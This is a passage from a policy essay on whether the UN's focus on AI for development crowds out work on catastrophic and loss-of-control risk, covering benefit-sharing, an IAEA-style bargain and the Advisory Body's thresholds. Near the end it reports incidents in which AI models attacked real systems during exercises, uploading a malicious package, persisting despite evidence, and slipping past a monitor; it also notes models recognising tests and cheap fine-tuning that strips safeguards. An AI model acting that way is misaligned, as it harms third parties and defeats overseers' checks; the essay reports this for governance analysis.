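All these efforts rest on the assumption that access to AI leads to development. The benefits that the Scientific Panel's members found in health and agriculture give this assumption some support, but a good average can hide unequal gains. For example, if a poor country tried out a foreign AI tutor in its schools, strong pupils' mathematics scores might rise by 0.4 standard deviations and weak pupils' by only 0.1.

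A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the two groups are the same size, the average rise is 0.25 standard deviations. That would take a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 60 per cent of it, if everyone else's score stayed the same.

The imagined tutor is a success by the standard of average benefit, and the country has gained from AI without building any. The result is worse by the standard of reaching the furthest behind first, because the gap between the two groups has grown by 0.3 even though both have learned more.

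The divide between countries can narrow while the divide within one widens. If pupils in a poor country gain more from AI on average than pupils in a rich one, the gap between the two countries will shrink, but the poor country's weakest pupils can still fall further behind their classmates. The UN's definition of success covers both divides, so a government would need separate results for weak and strong pupils as well as the average.

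### Falling prices

Price may become less of an obstacle because, as the Advisory Body's members observed in 2024, any given AI system gets cheaper over time. If, hypothetically, the price of a given capability fell tenfold every year, a service that costs $1,000 a month today would cost $100 a month in one year and $10 a month in two.

The divide could therefore also be measured by how many years a poor country is behind. At the imagined rate, a user with a hundredth of a rich user's budget could afford the same capability two years later. That delay would hardly matter to a school, since an AI tutor from two years earlier could still teach fractions. It would matter more to a ministry defending its computers against attackers who have this year's models.

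Falling prices help countries reach a basic level of AI access but do little to narrow the gap with the leaders. The price of a given level of capability falls, while the leading companies spend more each year to reach a higher one. Falling prices also favour renting AI over owning it, so a country's people could use more AI every year while its share of the world's compute shrinks.

Nor does a cheaper model help someone who has no electricity or phone, or who speaks a language the model handles badly.

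This affects how an AI fund should spend its money. If the same capability gets much cheaper each year, chips will lose value quickly, and a large national cluster could be a poor purchase for a country that is just starting. Guterres's 2025 report already suggested combining a small amount of local computing power with rented services. The cost of trained people, local-language data and reliable institutions is unlikely to fall as fast. According to a white paper launched by the Emirates Foundation in September 2026 and covered by the Khaleej Times, such institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years.

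## Whether development goals crowd out concern with catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

The UN's focus on AI for development has produced little development so far. The AI fund is still a proposal, and the capacity network is only five months old. But the focus may have taken time, authority and political support away from addressing severe risk, even though it has delivered little.

Development goals crowd out concern with severe risk only if that risk receives less attention than it would have if governments had judged AI by some other criterion. Suppose a committee spends nine hours on development and one on loss of control. If its members would otherwise have spent five hours on loss of control, the focus on development reduced that time by four hours. If they would not otherwise have met, it added an hour.

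The second case is quite realistic at the UN. In July 2023 several members of the Security Council doubted that it should discuss AI, and developing countries wanted access to the technology. A resolution on catastrophic risk alone might never have found more than 120 sponsors. Because no one can observe what would have happened in 2024 under a different goal, the best available evidence is any case where work on severe risk lost time, money or authority, considered alongside other possible explanations for the loss.

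People who worry most about severe risk usually argue that the UN does too little about it, which is different from arguing that development goals crowd it out. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the former Advisory Body member Jaan Tallinn told a meeting on AI safety that the most pressing danger was an unchecked race between laboratories towards superintelligence, and he called for a slowdown. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that to restrain advanced AI, governments would need to limit the compute used in training, concentrate AI chips in fewer places, restrict research and set up international verification. The UN's training network and two-day dialogue fall far short of this. That supports the claim that governments have neglected the danger, but they could have done so for reasons unrelated to development.

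### Agenda time

The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue organised its discussions around four themes, which included closing AI divides through capacity-building and digital access, and safe AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. On the opening day, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) listed safety, accountability and human oversight among the topics. Delegates could therefore raise loss of control under these headings, although a list of themes doesn't show how much time they spent on each.

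Discussions of "risk" are also not necessarily about losing control of AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as a discussion of the risks arising from the technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. Delegations could talk about these risks without mentioning loss of control.

The clearest change of agenda took place outside the UN, when development replaced safety as the main subject of the summit series that began at Bletchley with warnings of catastrophe. At the February 2026 summit in India, the hosts emphasised AI's impact and how countries share its benefits. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) links this emphasis to arguments for wider participation that are also influential at the UN.

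The change may not last, because each host chooses its own emphasis. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* reports early signs that the 2027 summit in Switzerland will return to safety and security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, still asked participants in the Indian summit to set up joint evaluations of the most dangerous AI capabilities and to involve the global South in work on biosecurity and loss of control.

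Other forums explain much of the UN's silence in 2024. Governments that worried about catastrophe had just created a place to discuss it, so they had less reason to fight over the wording of an Assembly resolution. This explanation is weaker for 2026, after the summits had changed direction. By then, however, company leaders were promoting another venue. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in June they discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Such a forum could draw discussion of catastrophic risk away from the UN, whatever the UN's own goals.

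### Money and staff

Development goals can take money from safety only if both draw on the same source. The AI fund would have been such a source, but nobody has paid into it, so both goals have gone without the money it could have provided. The Advisory Body suggested in its report to the UN that the fund could pay for a shared "governance stack" of tools for security and safety testing, so that small users would not have to bear the whole cost of checking systems themselves.

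Sangbu Kim of the World Bank also linked development to safety at the meeting where Tallinn spoke. He argued that developing countries need early training and partnerships with advanced economies so that they can build safety into AI systems before using them on a large scale. Money spent this way serves both goals, but it mostly protects people from systems already on the market and does little to help a laboratory control a model it has not yet released.

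Experts who work on one brief have less time for another. The Scientific Panel's members have written a brief on capacity-building, but their listed plans do not include one on loss of control. This is a small but real sign that development goals are displacing work on that risk. However, loss of control was one of the panel's headline findings in July, and its members can still add a brief on it.

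The UN's shortage of cash, rather than its focus on development, could explain most of the gaps in its work on catastrophic and loss-of-control risk. Its members haven't paid their dues, so it does less of everything. If governments had made safety the UN's main goal for AI, they would have had to pay for inspectors or testing laboratories, which cost more than a network of existing training centres.

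### Mandates

The UN's main programme on AI excludes military AI, and so leaves out nuclear command and autonomous weapons, two of the most obvious routes to catastrophe. The development criterion is a poor explanation for this exclusion, because states with advanced military AI have their own reasons for keeping the UN away from it.

Governments gave UN bodies little authority over civilian systems that people might lose control of, and the military exclusion doesn't explain why. A general reluctance to give the UN money or power may be the reason, since the talks on the Compact weakened its provisions on both safety and development finance.

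The case that development goals crowd out concern with catastrophic risk is stronger for the dialogue, because its stated purpose is to serve development. A delegate who proposes a session on systems that resist shutdown may first have to explain how it relates to that purpose, while a session on computing power for universities clearly fits.

The United States led the March 2024 resolution, which already left out catastrophic risk, and sponsored the one in July, so American opposition can't explain the wording of either. Its later opposition does help explain why the UN cannot do much more now. Several of the leading laboratories are American, and the United States rejected global governance of AI development in the Security Council in September 2026. If safety had been the UN's criterion, the United States would probably have resisted harder, since inspections would constrain American companies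 more than training courses do.

In July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give the global South real power over the rules for AI. She began her answer by saying that the UN is always "the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Anyone who wants the UN to give priority to loss of control faces the same limit, because the UN depends on its member states.

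### Spreading AI and restricting it

Development goals and efforts to prevent catastrophe conflict most directly over who should have advanced chips and models. *The Closing Window* advises governments to track AI hardware and preserve the concentration of its supply chain. This is meant to keep restraint possible if governments ever judge it necessary; the paper doesn't propose an immediate halt. Restraint is easier when only a few companies make the chips and only a few sites can train the largest models. UN bodies treat the same concentration as a problem to overcome. A government can't spread the means of building advanced AI as widely as possible and also keep them in a few places that inspectors can monitor.

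How much this matters depends on where the restrictions begin. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding rules only for systems that are trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations and are also well beyond earlier systems in capability. The lower figure is a thousand times the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that the European Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose. A university that adapts a small model to advise farmers would be far below Stauffacher's threshold, and he would leave the model's use to national law.

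Stauffacher compares his plan to banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national supervisors. The comparison is weakest where technology shifts the boundary between the two groups. Stauffacher concedes that compute becomes a poorer measure of capability as training methods improve, and wants regular reviews. If developers can build a dangerous model with less compute each year, regulators will have to lower the compute threshold, and the rules will come closer to covering the systems that poorer countries want.

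Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are harder to divide in this way. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access can move the danger elsewhere if people have no supervised alternative, because they may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved software or providers in countries with looser rules. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

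Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened models' safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The method worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could adapt through a company's service. He concludes that restricting open models leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is true, but it doesn't make the two kinds equally risky. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor how customers adapt it, close accounts and repair the fault, whereas nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

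Gomes proposes chip-level controls that could record large training runs and limit unapproved ones. Poorer countries could then keep using open models while outsiders checked the most dangerous uses. He acknowledges difficulties with older chips and civil liberties. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add that external monitoring of shared compute would limit the independence that sharing was meant to provide. They recommend starting with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and applications for the SDGs, which does little to spread dangerous capabilities.

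Under the March 2024 resolution, safe AI should "promote, not hinder" equitable access. This clause is the best textual evidence that development could displace safety if the two conflict. So far it could do little harm, because technology transfer is voluntary and companies decide for their own reasons whether to publish their models.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

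Some critics make the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction takes attention from demonstrated harms people already suffer. Hanna and Bender argued this in 2023 about speculation on future AI more broadly, and added that it suits technology companies. The editors of *Nature* told people that year to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replied to the editorial and recounts how existential risk had by then become a subject of discussion in the White House and Downing Street.

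Görgen (2026), an adviser to Brazil's government, makes an international version of the argument in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. He notes that executives of leading AI companies signed a public call for guardrails without saying who should pay for them, while the heads of three such companies published their own designs for regulation. He fears that the global South will supply data, energy and minerals and lose jobs, while the owners of the infrastructure collect the gains. He objects to who controls AI governance, and this objection would stand even if every warning of catastrophe were correct.

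A warning can be true even if a company benefits from it. Strict rules might protect established firms from smaller rivals and also prevent a disaster. The Advisory Body's 2024 survey is evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about loss of control.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

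1. 3,000 Americans in February 2024;
2. 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024;
3. 4,800 Americans in June 2024.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers based the texts on real news and had ChatGPT rewrite them in a single style. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

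| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | First measurement | Repeat in study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

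The researchers corrected the results in the table for the number of hypotheses they tested, since testing many makes some results look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction. After correction, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

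The study 1 result for immediate harm suggests that one worry can strengthen another, though the effect was weaker in study 3. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments in support of this view.

The findings are only loosely relevant to the UN. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, whereas the charge against the UN is that concern with development reduces attention to extinction. One group in their study read about AI's benefits, which is closer to the UN's message, but the published analysis concentrates on the existential headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas diplomats have two days a year and instructions from their governments, so they may have to drop a subject they consider important.

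Public opinion can still influence those instructions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, but that people grow more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, governments will feel more pressure over present harms whatever goal the UN chooses.

### The nuclear bargain

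A third view is that development and safety support each other. The most practical argument for this is that a safety regime has to cover the whole world. *Architecture Without an Architect?* compares AI with terrorism and cybersecurity, where people can move to another country or hide where they are. A government with no stake in the rules has little reason to enforce them against a company that brings it investment.

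The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for giving such governments a stake. It opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit military use. States accept inspections and monitoring, known as safeguards, and in return receive help with nuclear power, medicine and agriculture. The Advisory Body called this a "grand bargain". Inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. The agency can't punish violations itself, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

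The Advisory Body's members doubted that the bargain would transfer easily to AI. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and well-defined processes, many of them under state control, while AI has countless uses and private companies hold much of its most powerful technology. An early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful use had also not worked as its designers hoped. The members preferred a dispersed version of CERN as a model for sharing resources.

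They did not reject a bargain. They wrote that if regulation ever had to be enforceable, a global mechanism might combine red lines with pooled research and shared benefits. They also said that governments might later want to include access to AI's benefits in a larger institution, and gave the IAEA and CERN as examples.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three main criticisms of an IAEA for AI: states disagree about the risk, software is intangible, and the IAEA has itself failed. It replies that testing models would provide evidence about the risk, and that inspectors could monitor a large training run much as they monitor uranium enrichment. The Scientific Panel's finding that some models recognise tests weakens the first reply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also identifies a political obstacle, since AI has had no event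 like the bombing of Hiroshima to unite governments.

### Trading AI benefits for restraint

Several recent proposals adapt the bargain to AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could receive AI benefits if they follow safety standards, and could refuse to share high-risk models with countries outside the agreement. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution, technology transfer and measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs monitoring of advanced models, similar to IAEA reporting, with help for developing countries modelled on World Health Organization and World Trade Organization programmes.

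Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risk unless access is part of the same agreement. He calls for shared regional computing centres, public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and help with adapting open models. He warns that many people in the global South believe nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so access to AI would have to be real, funded and early.

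The UN's AI fund is unfunded and late. If Stauffacher is right, the UN struggles to address severe risk partly because it has delivered too little development. Poorer countries that have waited two years for a fund may not trust a promise of access to AI in return for accepting inspections.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an American-led forum outside the UN. It would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Governments would have a clear reason to comply, but the United States would have great influence over the rules and, through its companies, over access to AI.

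A reward gives recipients a reason to keep an agreement only if the provider can withdraw it. A provider can cut off access to a company's model or rented compute, but not to an open model that people have already downloaded. This power also makes the recipient dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state could let other countries come to rely on its systems and then threaten to cut them off over an unrelated policy. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise places benefit-sharing within the rivalry between the United States and China, which strongly affects who receives AI's benefits.

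Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them. A similar promise about the most advanced AI would change little for now, because most countries can't build it. They could still help by refusing to host secret training runs and by keeping dangerous models from criminals. But Tallinn is worried about the race between the leading laboratories, and a training centre in Zambia doesn't give any of them a reason to slow down.

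Proponents of a treaty therefore ask the leading countries to restrain themselves too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that every party promise not to develop superintelligence, and to help or at least not impede reasonable efforts to prevent its development in countries outside the treaty. Sharing benefits might make this promise easier to accept, since a country that stopped competing would still gain from AI. But Dennis and colleagues caution that if sharing technology brings a trailing country closer to the leaders, that country may decide a race is worth entering.

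The UN currently offers help without asking for safeguards in return. Its capacity network can teach officials to test AI systems, which makes a later agreement easier to carry out, but countries can join without restricting anything.

### An illustrative choice

Suppose sharing AI's benefits broadly is worth 100 and sharing them unevenly is worth 70. Governments can share them broadly and accept a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, or share them unevenly and accept a 1 per cent chance. The expected value of each option is its benefit multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, plus the value of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of one.

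| Value of a catastrophe | Option A: broad sharing, 5 per cent risk | Option B: uneven sharing, 1 per cent risk | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 69.3 | A |
| −642.5 | 62.9 | 62.9 | Equal |
| −1,000 | 45 | 59.3 | B |

If a catastrophe is valued at 0, it destroys the benefits but does no further damage, and option A is clearly better. If it is valued at minus 1,000, it is ten times as bad as broad sharing is good, and option B is better even though it leaves many people with less. The better option changes at minus 642.5.

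No UN text on AI gives weights of this kind. In the 2030 Agenda, governments promised to leave no one behind. That promise favours option A when the risks are similar, but it doesn't specify how much extra risk to accept for wider access. A government that ignores the question still sets a weight implicitly through each policy that affects both access and risk.

People can dispute the probabilities as much as the values. The example assumes that broad sharing makes catastrophe more likely. If sharing instead brought more countries into a safety agreement and lowered the risk under option A to 1 per cent, option A's expected value would be 89 with a catastrophe valued at minus 1,000, compared with 59.3 for option B. Option A would have the higher expected value at any risk below 3.7 per cent. People who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about access, depending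 on whether they expect sharing to spread dangerous capabilities or to strengthen control over them.

### Have the Advisory Body's thresholds been reached?

The Advisory Body's members had named three possible triggers for work on an international agency: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, untraceable systems and signs of superintelligence. The evidence from 2026 is strongest on the first. The Scientific Panel found that reliable methods of control are lacking. In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had been more reassuring about existing systems, concluding that they lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work.

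In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

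Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reported that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect a problem this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But the models did not go beyond their assigned tasks, try to hide their actions or coordinate with other AI systems. The company had switched off safeguards for the exercises, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

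The incidents show that a capable model can cause harm outside its test environment after an ordinary human error, and that its developer may misjudge it beforehand. They don't show that these models are uncontrollable, but the first threshold, as the members worded it, requires only a prospect of uncontrollable systems. Together, the panel's findings and these incidents give governments good reason to consider that threshold reached. A government that reads "prospect" as an imminent and demonstrated danger could still disagree.

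The second threshold is harder to assess because systems that leave no trace are hard to count. Anthropic's four incidents are not examples of untraceable deployment, since the company traced them all, though it identified one from January only in August, after a first search had missed it. Untraceable deployment is still plausible, because an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no company records to search.

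The members required only signs of superintelligence and did not define what would count as one. The panel's finding that AI agents beat human researchers on some short engineering tasks could be treated as an early sign, but someone could also wait until AI is far more capable than people at nearly everything, when an agency might be too late. *The Closing Window* argues that no reliable indicators exist before the point of no return.

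When governments created the panel and the dialogue in 2025, they did not ask either to decide whether AI had crossed a threshold. The panel could examine the question in a thematic brief but could not recommend an agency.
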